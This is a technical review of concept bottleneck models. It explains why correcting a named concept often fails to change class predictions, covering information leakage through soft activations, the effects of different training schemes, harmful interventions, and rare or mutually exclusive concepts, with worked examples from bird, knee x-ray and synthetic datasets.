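# Why concepts fail to control class predictions in concept bottleneck models, and what concept whitening can do about it

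## How a concept bottleneck model decides, and what it means for a concept to control a class

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies in two steps. It first predicts named concepts that a person can recognise, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Researchers build CBMs mostly for images, often for use in medicine. For example, a radiologist may want to know why a network graded a knee as severely arthritic, and to correct it if it mistook an artefact for a bone spur. Early versions, for faces and animals, date from 2009. The modern form comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on it.

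Changing a concept in a concept bottleneck model often doesn't change the predicted class, even when that concept matters. The class prediction can barely change even if the model predicts nearly every concept correctly. The design seems to rule this out, because the class prediction runs through the concepts.

### From photograph to species

Much of the evidence on CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found it in 72 of 123 papers on these models since 2020. Caltech, which hosts CUB, lists 11,788 images of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image.

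Koh and colleagues cleaned up those attributes before using them, because each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and workers disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. They then dropped every attribute that held for fewer than 10 species. This left 112 concepts, which later work commonly reuses. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts 28 groups among them, such as wing colour and size. Because of the vote, two birds of one species always share the same concept labels, even if one is a drab juvenile or has its belly hidden behind a branch.

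The concept encoder g turns the photograph x into 112 numbers, ĉ = g(x), one activation per concept. The hat marks a prediction, and c without a hat means the true concept labels. The head f turns those numbers into a predicted species, ŷ = f(ĉ). In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the encoder is a large image network and the head is one linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept activations plus a constant.

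Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo, which looks a lot like a yellow-billed cuckoo apart from the bill. The bill is in shadow, and the encoder gives "black bill" an activation of only 0.2. The head's weight on that concept is +2 for the black-billed species and −2 for the yellow-billed one. After all 112 terms are added up, the black-billed species scores 1 point lower than the yellow-billed one, so its probability is 27% if we ignore the other 198 species. A birdwatcher sees that the bill is black and changes the activation from 0.2 to 1. This shifts the difference in scores by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, so the black-billed species now leads by 2.2 points and its probability rises to 90%.

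In an intervention, a user overwrites a predicted concept and reruns the head. The new value is usually the true one, but the user can also enter a false one to see how the class prediction responds.

The 0.2 in this example is a soft concept, meaning that the head receives a real number, either a probability or a logit (the log-odds form of a probability, which can take any value). A hard concept reaches the head as only 0 or 1. Park (2026) explains in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that with hard concepts, the head receives only information about which concepts are present in the photograph. It therefore has no information about how confident the encoder was. This made little difference to accuracy in Park's runs, which reached 67.5% with soft concepts and 67.3% with hard ones on CUB, a difference within the noise, and 39.3% and 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images.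 However, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that hard models started well below its own soft models and gained little from corrections until a user had fixed a large share of the concepts.

### Three ways to train it, and what they did to interventions

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In the table, Lᶜ is the penalty for wrong concepts, Lʸ is the penalty for a wrong class, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the concept penalty. The last column gives each scheme's error rates on CUB.

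| Training | What the encoder g minimises | What the head f minimises | Species error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lᶜ(g(x), c) | Lʸ(f(c), y), using true concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Lᶜ(g(x), c) | Lʸ(f(g(x)), y), with g already trained | 24.3% |
| Joint | Lʸ(f(g(x)), y) + λLᶜ(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | Lʸ(f(g(x)), y) | the same | 17.5% |

The joint model approaches an ordinary network as λ shrinks towards zero, and the sequential model as λ grows very large. The joint model in the table used λ = 0.01 and closed most of the accuracy gap. Koh and colleagues attributed this to joint training, which lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the task. The adjustment was not visible in the model's concept error, which was 3.1%, slightly lower than the 3.4% of the other two models.

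Their second task was grading knee x-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, with 10 clinical concepts. The bottleneck did not increase the error on this task. The root mean square error was 0.418 for the joint and sequential models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Intervening by supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Interventions also helped on the bird task, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The procedure was more awkward there because the head of a joint or sequential bird model takes logits, and no logit corresponds exactly to "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also replaced whole groups at once, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept.

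The training scheme also mattered. On the x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and better than them once all 10 concepts were true. This makes sense because its head had learned from true concepts. But when Koh and colleagues cut λ to 0.01 on the x-ray task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly *raised* the error. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how a model will respond to interventions. The accuracies, from 2020, are dated, but that conclusion has held up.

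### Control, and the yardstick for it

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis without causing it. Setting the swelling concept to match a swollen knee can properly change the model's prediction, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. A concept's control over a class therefore means, here, the change in the model's predicted class when someone changes that concept's value and leaves the other activations alone.

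The last condition matters because concepts often occur together. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives the example of training photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier's output could then correlate with the presence of cars even if the classifier responds only to bicycles. A correlation between a concept and the output therefore does not show that the concept controls the output. Testing for control requires changing the concept and checking whether the output changes.

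More control is not always better, though. A head that swings wildly on "black bill" when telling a gull from a hummingbird has a fault of its own. What we need is the effect that a concept *ought* to have, and the natural yardstick is the best possible predictor built from the true concept labels. Call the concept in question j, and write C₋ⱼ for all the others. The effect that the labels warrant is

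P(Y = y | Cⱼ = 1, C₋ⱼ) − P(Y = y | Cⱼ = 0, C₋ⱼ),

that is, how much more likely class y becomes when concept j is present and the rest stay as they are. The model's effect is the same difference computed with its own head, once with the activation of j at its "present" value and once at "absent". Control falls short when the model's effect is weaker than the warranted one.

In the cuckoo example, the weights on "black bill" are ±2, so changing the concept from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the black-billed species from 14% to 90%, an effect of 76 points. Suppose that is the correct effect according to the true labels. A second model makes the same prediction for this photograph, 27%, but its weights on the bill are ±0.1 and its other terms make up the difference. In that model, the same change raises the probability only from 26% to 30%. This effect of 4 points is 72 points too small,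 and nobody would notice without intervening on the concept.

Some concepts should have no effect on the class prediction. Mutual information helps distinguish them from concepts that should have an effect but don't. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when A and B are independent. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known.

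A concept is irrelevant if it adds no information about the class, whatever else is known. It is redundant if it is informative alone but adds nothing once the other concepts are known, so that I(Y;Cⱼ) > 0 while I(Y;Cⱼ|C₋ⱼ) = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "dark colour" and "black", where knowing that an animal is black already tells us that it is dark. Ignoring an irrelevant or redundant concept is therefore not a fault in the head. Testing concepts one at a time can also miss concepts that matter. Suppose two concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and the class is present exactly when one of them is present but not both. Each concept alone has zero mutual information with the class, even though the two together determine it and flipping either one changes it.

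Skirzyński and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a concept that should affect the class prediction but doesn't. They generated pictures of two types of cartoon robot, using their own rule to link body parts to type, so they knew the true weight of each part. Having knees counts against one type. They then prevented the head from giving knees a negative weight, as a practitioner might who believed knees could only count in favour, and the weight went to zero. Before interventions, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, because the encoder detected knees no better than chance and the head now ignored its output. But correcting every concept raised the constrained model's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, against about 8 for the unconstrained model. Losing control of a concept can improve accuracy when no concepts are corrected, which is one reason why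 training does not prevent it.

Every species in CUB has one fixed profile of 112 labels, so a concept adds information beyond the other 111 only if some pair of species differs in that concept alone. Otherwise it counts as redundant, and flipping it gives a profile that no species matches, so there is no correct class to compare the prediction with. One solution is to measure a concept's effect while some of the others are still unknown, as they are when a birdwatcher corrects one group at a time. Another is to compare the model with a head trained on the true labels, which gives a prediction for any profile, real or not. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) does roughly this for a whole model. Its intervention score is the accuracy of a head trained separately on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model under test after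 a user has corrected all its concepts. Because the score combines all the concepts, it can miss one that has too little effect if a redundant one has too much. But it detects failures that concept accuracy misses. Two of the paper's soft models had perfect concept accuracy, yet one scored 0 and the other 0.67.

### Complete concept sets and leakage

A set of concepts C is complete when, once C is known, the input X adds no further information about the class Y, that is, I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the idea to this literature and scores a set of concepts by how accurately one can predict from them alone. Knab and colleagues point out that the CBM design implicitly assumes completeness. CUB satisfies this assumption by construction because each species has a unique concept profile.

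In most real tasks, the listed concepts don't fully determine the class. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. Interventions correct only the listed concepts, so they cannot supply this missing information. In one version of the robot task, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the concept list. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

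An incomplete set also gives the encoder a reason to smuggle. Suppose it outputs 0.91 for "black wings" when the bird is a crow and 0.97 when it is a blackbird. Both numbers mean "present", and both count as correct, but a head that reads the decimals can now tell the two apart. This is leakage: information in a concept's activation, about the class or about other concepts, that the true label does not contain. Write Ĉᵢ for the activation of concept i and Cᵢ for its true label. There is leakage about the class when

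I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y),

and leakage about another concept j when

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

Parisini and colleagues use a close variant of the second test that compares two activations with each other instead of comparing an activation with a label. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) prefer a single quantity for the whole bottleneck, I(Y;Ĉ|C), which is how much information the activations add about the class when all the true concept labels are already known.

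The two tests for leakage can disagree. A badly predicted concept may leak and still pass the first test, because the inequality compares only total information, and the concept's errors can lose more information about the class than the leak adds. The conditional quantity I(Y;Ĉ|C) avoids that problem but can't detect leakage when the concept set is complete. On CUB the true concept labels already determine the species, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is zero whatever the encoder does, even if the activation for "black wings" alone identifies half the species. The concept-by-concept versions of the tests matter most for control, because if the exact activation of the wing concept already identifies the cuckoo, the head can predict that class without a large weight on the bill concept.

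Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that leakage about other concepts always is, but that leakage about the class can be useful, if well controlled, when the concepts are insufficient. Proposals for restoring control reflect similar disagreements and fall into four groups. The first tries to purify the concepts so that each activation carries only its own meaning, most bluntly by passing only 0s and 1s to the head. The second uses concept whitening, which removes the linear correlations between the activations in a layer and then rotates the layer so that chosen axes line up with named concepts. The third keeps the links between concepts and models them. Park notes that a black crown usually comes with a black throat, so a user who corrects one should see the other change as well. The fourth permits leakage but keeps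 the leaked information in a part of the representation that interventions do not change. Espinosa Zarlenga defends this approach, arguing that an incomplete concept set cannot give an accurate model without leakage.

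## How leaked information takes over the work of a concept

A soft concept carries more information than its label, even when it isn't trained to. If the encoder's last step is linear, each concept's logit is a weighted sum of the network's internal features for a photograph, h, plus a constant: μ = w·h + b. The points where μ = 0 form a flat surface that separates "black bill" from "no black bill". The yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of the surface the photograph falls, but the logit also gives its distance from the surface, which is |μ| divided by the length of w. Converting the logit to a probability compresses the scale but keeps different values distinct, so the head can still use the distance.

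A single activation therefore gives a photograph's position along one direction in feature space, and a second concept with different weights gives its position along another. Two birds with black bills and long tails have the same two labels, but their activations put them at different points on a two-dimensional plot. If cuckoos cluster in one region of that plot, the head can learn where that region is. If there were as many independent concepts as features in h, the head could recover h exactly and would have all the information an ordinary network uses to predict the class.

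Ordinary training does nothing to stop this leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept penalty requires each activation to contain its concept but lets it contain other information too. An activation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the penalty. They tested this on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, with an object's shape as the class. Orientation had no bearing on the class, yet the CBM's activations removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concepts removed. The figure for an ordinary network was 43%, so the bottleneck cut the irrelevant information by about half.

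### Accuracy from irrelevant concepts

A head can predict the class better than chance from this by-product alone. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder before the head, so the class labels did not influence the encoder. The task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as odd or even. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", but the training and test images included no 4s or 5s, so every concept label was 0. These constant labels give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but the head reached 69%.

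No image showed a 4 or a 5, so the right answer to both concept questions was always "no", but the activations still varied from image to image. The "is 4" activation had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they differ most, and the "is 5" activation had a correlation of −0.67. That component alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the two activations in effect gave the head noisy measurements of it.

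The digits 4 and 5 are arguably still related to the task, so Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no meaning. They took 500 images each of 0, 1, 6 and 7, drew random flat surfaces through the space of pixel values, and labelled each image by which side of each surface it fell on. One head received the true 0-or-1 labels of these random concepts, and another received an encoder's soft predictions of them. The table gives each head's accuracy at telling odd from even, averaged over 10 runs.

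| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working straight from the pixels reached 99%. The leakage is the 14 points that soft values added to the 78.3% for hard concepts. The 78.3% itself doesn't count as leakage under the earlier definition, because the true labels hold that information. But since random concepts can reach 78.3%, good accuracy is no evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. Hard concepts probably levelled off because the experimenters drew all the pixel weights from between 0 and 1, which makes every random concept roughly a measure of how much ink is on the page. Fifty more thresholds on nearly the same quantity add little information, but the exact values still differ slightly between concepts, and the head can use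 those differences.

In a smaller task, Mahinpei and colleagues scattered 900 points on a plane, divided them equally among three mutually exclusive concepts, and drew a class boundary that cut across the concepts. About 60% of the points belonged to the positive class. A head given only the true concept must assign every point within a concept to the same class, and it reached 74.5% accuracy. The encoder identified the concept correctly 87.0% of the time, so a head that relied only on the predicted concept should do worse than 74.5%. The head that used the encoder's output reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% for a network given the raw features.

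The reason is that the concepts exclude one another, so the three activations also lay on a plane. The encoder distorted the data only slightly and left the class boundary mostly intact. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed the activations through a sigmoid, which converts logits into probabilities, the distortion increased and accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the data were the same in both runs. A CBM's accuracy can therefore depend on a technical choice about the encoder's output, and it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well the concepts explain the class.

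*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar result for clusters of artificial data whose concept labels contained no information about the class. Soft concepts also gave high accuracy there, but hard concepts reduced accuracy to about 50%.

### What joint training adds

The leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments was accidental, because nothing in the encoder's training favoured information about the class. Joint training encourages leakage, because storing class information in the activations can lower the class penalty. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the activation for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps to predict the class "male".

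Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured the effect with the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. For each of the 10 clinical concepts, they trained CBMs with that concept alone and compared the models' errors with those of a head that received the concept's true value. The table gives root mean square errors in the predicted arthritis grade.

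| Model | One concept (range over the 10) | All 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Joint models with a single concept did almost as well as joint models with all 10. In the most striking case, the tenth concept's true value alone gave an error of 0.80, while a joint model with only that concept gave 0.44. A single number, nominally representing one clinical sign, was enough to match the error of the ordinary network in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

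Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential and independent models as similar to the head with true concept values, and took this as support for training the encoder separately. But the sequential model matched or beat the true concept value on all 10 concepts, by as much as 0.09. Given the digit experiments, some of that advantage was probably also due to leakage, though on a much smaller scale.

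The one-concept models matter for control in larger models because, if one activation can hold enough information to grade the knee, a head with 10 activations can do without most of them. The class penalty then does not determine how the head divides its weight among the 10.

An experiment by Parisini and colleagues shows how one concept can take over from another. The class was positive if either of two binary concepts was present. In a hard model, the encoder's predictions for concept 1 were mostly close to 0 or 1, as they should be. In a jointly trained soft model with the concept penalty at full weight (λ = 1), the predictions split into finer groups according to the class and concept 2. When λ was reduced to 0.01, the distribution of concept 1's activation looked more like the class than like concept 1.

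When concept 1 is absent, concept 2 alone determines the class, so flipping concept 2 should reverse the prediction. In a model like this one, flipping it may have little effect because the head can use concept 1's activation to predict the class instead.

### Where the encoder looks

Concept predictions can also draw on the wrong part of the picture. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a chosen output. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for concepts in the CUB bird photographs, and the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird in both the independent and joint models. They tried several ways of making the map for "leg colour", and none highlighted the legs. They cautioned that the maps might be inaccurate, since existing methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

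Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided that problem by blacking out parts of the bird in each picture and recording how far the concept predictions moved on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the part that a concept refers to moved its prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was covered, which Raman and colleagues attribute to inference from the body or head. The gap was wider, at 0.144 against 0.095, in everyday scenes from the COCO collection, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons.

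Raman and colleagues also used artificial images in which each position independently held a square or a triangle. All the networks predicted these concepts perfectly, but an adversary who could change any pixel *outside* the relevant position could move a concept's prediction by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. This test is harsh because it doesn't limit how strange the altered image may look. A seven-layer network did much better when the researchers blacked out shapes instead. Blacking out the relevant shape moved its predictions by 0.500, while blacking out the others moved them by only 0.052.

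The result for birds is therefore probably due more to the photographs and their labels than to the networks. All birds of a species share the same labels, even when the tail is hidden, so an encoder that used only the tail to predict tail concepts would do badly on some photographs. An encoder that identified the species and output that species' labels would get all 112 concepts right.

Raman and colleagues rightly treat this as separate from leakage, because a tail colour inferred from the head can be correct and contain no extra information. But an encoder that infers its concepts from the species has already identified the class, and soft activations can easily carry that information to the class predictor.

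### A majority vote with one vote hidden

Bird concepts are so entangled that it is hard to say how much any one activation should reveal. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task where one can calculate this. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, from a normal distribution centred on zero (here x and y are coordinates, not the image and the class). The three concepts were "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive", and the class was positive when at least two of them were present. The model's input was seven features computed from the numbers, which were enough to determine all three. They then left "z is positive" off the concept list and trained a joint CBM with two activations, one for each remaining concept.

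Suppose a head receives only the true labels of the two listed concepts. Each concept is present half the time, so there are three cases.

| Listed concepts | Share of examples | Chance that the class is positive | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1/4 | 1 | 100% |
| One present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Neither present | 1/4 | 0 | 100% |

The outcome depends on z only when the listed concepts disagree. In those cases the head can do no better than chance, so the best possible overall accuracy is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 75%.

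The paper's appendix wrongly gives a ceiling of about 83%. The calculation assumes that the head has two-thirds of the information it needs and can guess the remaining third correctly half the time (⅔ + ⅓ × ½). But the hidden concept determines the answer in half of the examples, not a third. The network that Mahinpei and colleagues trained on the true labels of x and y scored 75%.

They mostly reported a different measure, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best score for each example is its chance of being positive, from the third column of the table. Half of the positive examples then score 1 and half score ½, while half of the negative examples score ½ and half score 0. The positives that score 1 score higher than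 every negative, which contributes ½ to the AUC. The positives that score ½ score higher than half of the negatives and tie with the rest, which contributes ½ × (½ + ¼) = ⅜. The total is 0.875, which is exactly what the network trained on true labels reached.

The joint CBM reached 0.999, with an accuracy above 90%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy beyond the best achievable from the true concepts. By that definition, at least 15 points of this model's accuracy came from leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues then tested whether the two activations predicted z. Since z is independent of x and y, each activation should have predicted it with an AUC of 0.5. Instead, the activation for x predicted z with an AUC of 0.75 and the activation for y with 0.74, even though they predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

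Two concept activations can easily encode three variables. Suppose the activation for x is 0.9 when x and z are both positive, 0.7 when only x is, 0.3 when only z is, and 0.1 when neither is. Let the activation for y follow the same pattern, with y in place of x. With a threshold of 0.5, both concept predictions are always correct. The head can add the two activations and predict the positive class when the sum exceeds 1. If x and y are both positive, the sum is at least 1.4. If neither is, it is at most 0.6. If they disagree, it is 1.2 when z is positive and 0.8 when it isn't, so the class prediction is always correct too. These values are invented, but the activation for x predicts z with an AUC of exactly 0.75, in line with what the experiment found.

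When Mahinpei and colleagues supervised all three concepts, leakage fell, but each activation still predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. They also left z out of the concept list and added a spare activation to hold it. The spare activation did not reliably capture z (AUC 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs), and the activations for x and y still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

### What happens to the weights and the corrections

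The three concepts count equally in the true rule for the majority task. The invented head above gives equal weight to x and y and no weight to z, yet changing z reverses its prediction in half of all cases. Part of the apparent influence of x and y therefore comes from z. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar distortion in their trained models, where x appeared to matter more to the class than it does in the true rule. They also found misleading weights in a model with whitened concepts.

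On the bird task, Margeloiu and colleagues calculated how much each concept contributed to the class prediction and checked how well these contributions matched those in a head that used true concept labels. The R² (1 is a perfect match) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Leakage may not explain all of the mismatch, because many bird concepts are redundant and two heads could rely on different ones even without leakage.

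Espinosa Zarlenga provides the missing baseline, for a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. He listed the five activations with the largest weights for each species. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point shared an average of 4.45 of the five. A leaky model with 500 additional, unnamed activations shared only 2.01 with an independent model, so most of its largest weights were on different activations. But the same leaky design shared 4.31 after a change to its training objective, so whether the head uses leaked information to bypass the named concepts depends on how the model is trained.

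A more basic problem with corrections is that intervening on a scalar concept overwrites its activation, including any information that had leaked into it. Suppose only x is positive in an example from the majority task. Under the invented scheme, the activations are 0.7 and 0.1, their sum is 0.8, and the head correctly predicts the negative class. If a user confirms that x is positive and sets its activation to 1, the sum rises to 1.1 and the prediction becomes wrong. The original activation already marked x correctly as positive, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 also encoded z, and the intervention erased that information. Across all examples, setting x to its true value lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Correcting y as well leaves it at 75%, the most that the two listed concepts can support.

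This is a likely reason why true concept values raised the error in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with λ = 0.01. More recently, Almudévar and colleagues reported that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, which they attribute to leaked information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also describes a model, CT-CBM, that lost accuracy when the experimenters replaced its activations with true values. The paper by Margeloiu and colleagues can't be used as evidence here because its text ranks joint and sequential models below independent ones for interventions, but the caption of the accompanying chart ranks them above.

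Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, give the problem a name and a definition. Let S be the set of concepts that a user corrects, R(S) the model's average class loss after those corrections, and R(∅) its average loss before any. The intervention harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

and the intervention is harmful when this is above zero. They separate the harm from correcting every concept from the harm from correcting only some, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and few users will check them all. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, since the loss may rise after a few corrections and come down again by the end.

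Verghese and colleagues also found more harm in models with less complete concept lists, as the majority task would suggest. Overwriting an activation may destroy leaked information, which the other true concepts can replace only if the list is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models fit this account. With an incomplete list of 22 concepts, some of the leaky models hardly responded to corrections, but this did not necessarily happen when he trained the same designs on a complete list.

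## Why rare and overlapping concepts have little effect on the class

A concept can also lose its effect on the class without any leakage. Even a head that receives only 0s and 1s may make little use of a concept that is rare or that overlaps heavily with another.

### A concept in 2% of photographs

Concept membership is sparse when each concept is present in only a small share of examples or classes. For example, a concept present in 2% of bird photographs belongs to four species if there are 200 equally common species and all birds of a species share the same labels.

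On average, the concept's label can give at most

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

of information about the species, while naming one of 200 equally likely species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The average hides a large difference between photographs. When the concept is present, it narrows 200 species to 4, which is worth 5.6 bits. When it is absent, it rules out only 4 of the 200, which is worth 0.03 bits. Training minimises an average loss, so it has little to gain from this concept, even though the concept is very informative where it occurs.

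Average importance scores have the same problem. A concept's importance is often measured by shuffling its values among the images and recording how far accuracy falls. If the concept is present in 2% of images, shuffling changes its value in only 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9% of them, so accuracy can fall by at most about 3.9 points. For a concept present in half the images, the limit is 50 points. But 98% of the images that had the rare concept lose it in the shuffle, so accuracy on those images could fall from 100% to 2%.

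A low average score is therefore no evidence that a rare concept lacks control, and rarity doesn't make the concept's warranted effect any smaller.

Rarity can reduce the effect that a head learns, though, because the encoder makes mistakes. Suppose a class is present exactly when the concept is, so the warranted effect is 100 points, and the encoder predicts the concept in 90% of the images that have it and in 5% of those that don't. The table shows what a head would learn from these hard predictions (the numbers are again invented).

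| Concept present in | Chance of the class if the encoder reports the concept | Chance of the class if it doesn't | Effect the head learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| 2% of images | 27% | 0.2% | 27 points |

The encoder is equally good in both rows, but most of its positive predictions of the rare concept are wrong. It makes sense for the head to discount them, but a birdwatcher who is certain of the concept and enters its value by hand gets the same 27 points. A head trained independently on true labels avoids this problem. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that interventions generally worked best with independent training, and they suggest the same reason.

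The robot experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues include an extreme case with ProbCBM, a model that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training matches these vectors to the encoder's output, so when the encoder couldn't recognise a concept, the two vectors were nearly identical and the correction gave the head almost no information.

### How researchers handle rare concepts

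Koh and colleagues mostly removed rare concepts. Their bird model used only concepts present in at least 10 of the 200 species in CUB, or 5%, so a concept present in 2% of photographs would have been excluded. For the knee x-rays, they started with 18 clinical concepts and dropped 8, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. These had too few positive examples for the encoder to learn, and including them made the predicted arthritis grade less accurate. Some of the absences were assumed, because radiologists had assessed most of these concepts only in patients with arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis of the same x-rays and counted the concepts as absent in everyone else.

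The majority vote on bird labels can also make concepts rarer. If an attribute is visible in 40% of the birds of every species, the vote marks it as absent from all of them.

Even the 112 concepts that remained were present in only about a tenth of images on average, so Koh and colleagues gave positive labels extra weight in the concept penalty. *DF-CBM* (2026), a model for detecting deepfakes, does the same with a weight equal to the number of negative labels divided by the number of positive ones. For a concept present in 2% of images, that weight would be 49. The extra weight pushes the encoder to detect the concept, but it also inflates the activations, since an image with no evidence for or against the concept would get 0.5 instead of 0.02. It also leaves the concept just as rare in the head's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead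 adds synthetic examples of each rare concept until its frequency passes a threshold.

A concept can also be common overall but rare within a class. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of a class's training images that show the concept. In CUB, 67.2% of class–concept pairs had coverage below 5%, and 53.9% had none. Many of the pairs with no coverage involve traits the species doesn't have, such as yellow bellies on crows.

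Ahammed and colleagues then tested how well a simple classifier could read concepts from the features of a concept-supervised model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier scored 0.031 lower on the quarter of CUB pairs with the least coverage than on the quarter with the most. The gap was 0.094 for celebrity faces and 0.084 for skin lesions. But when they removed all the training evidence for selected CUB pairs, their own model's score barely changed, from 0.679 to 0.682. They attribute this to the model's design, which shares information between related pairs. An ordinary concept-supervised model, though, scored only 0.017 lower without that evidence, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

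There is little direct evidence that rarity weakens control. Ahammed and colleagues measured how well features represent concepts, not how the class responds when someone changes a concept. Their model also has a residual channel (extra activations tied to no named concept), so it isn't a strict CBM. A better test would be to make one concept rarer, keep its true effect on the class fixed, and then intervene on it. This test could use the robot generator of Skirzyński and colleagues, which lets the experimenter set how often each body part appears.

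### Concepts that exclude one another

Rare concepts can also depend on each other without showing much correlation. If two concepts are each present in a share p of images and never occur together, their correlation is

(0 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p).

Correlation is a poor way to detect dependence between rare concepts. If two concepts never appear together and each is present in half of the images, their correlation is −1. If each is present in only 2% of images, the correlation is −0.02, the lowest possible for concepts that rare, even though the presence of one still rules out the other. Similarly, if a concept in 2% of images always appears with another that is present in half of them, their correlation is only 0.14.

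This matters when the encoder's predictions are uncertain. For example, it might give two mutually exclusive concepts an activation of 0.5 each. If a user then confirms one of them, the other should fall to 0, but in an ordinary CBM it stays at 0.5. A table of correlations would not reveal this error.

Two mutually exclusive bird concepts that are each present 10% of the time, the average in CUB, have a correlation of −0.11. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) includes a chart that groups pairs of CUB concepts by correlation, and 4,011 of its 5,095 pairs fall between −0.2 and 0.2. A mutually exclusive pair in that range would be indistinguishable from an unrelated pair. Most mutually exclusive pairs are probably missing from the chart, because the comparison needs images in which both concepts are present. The 112 concepts form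 6,216 pairs, about 1,100 more than the chart includes.

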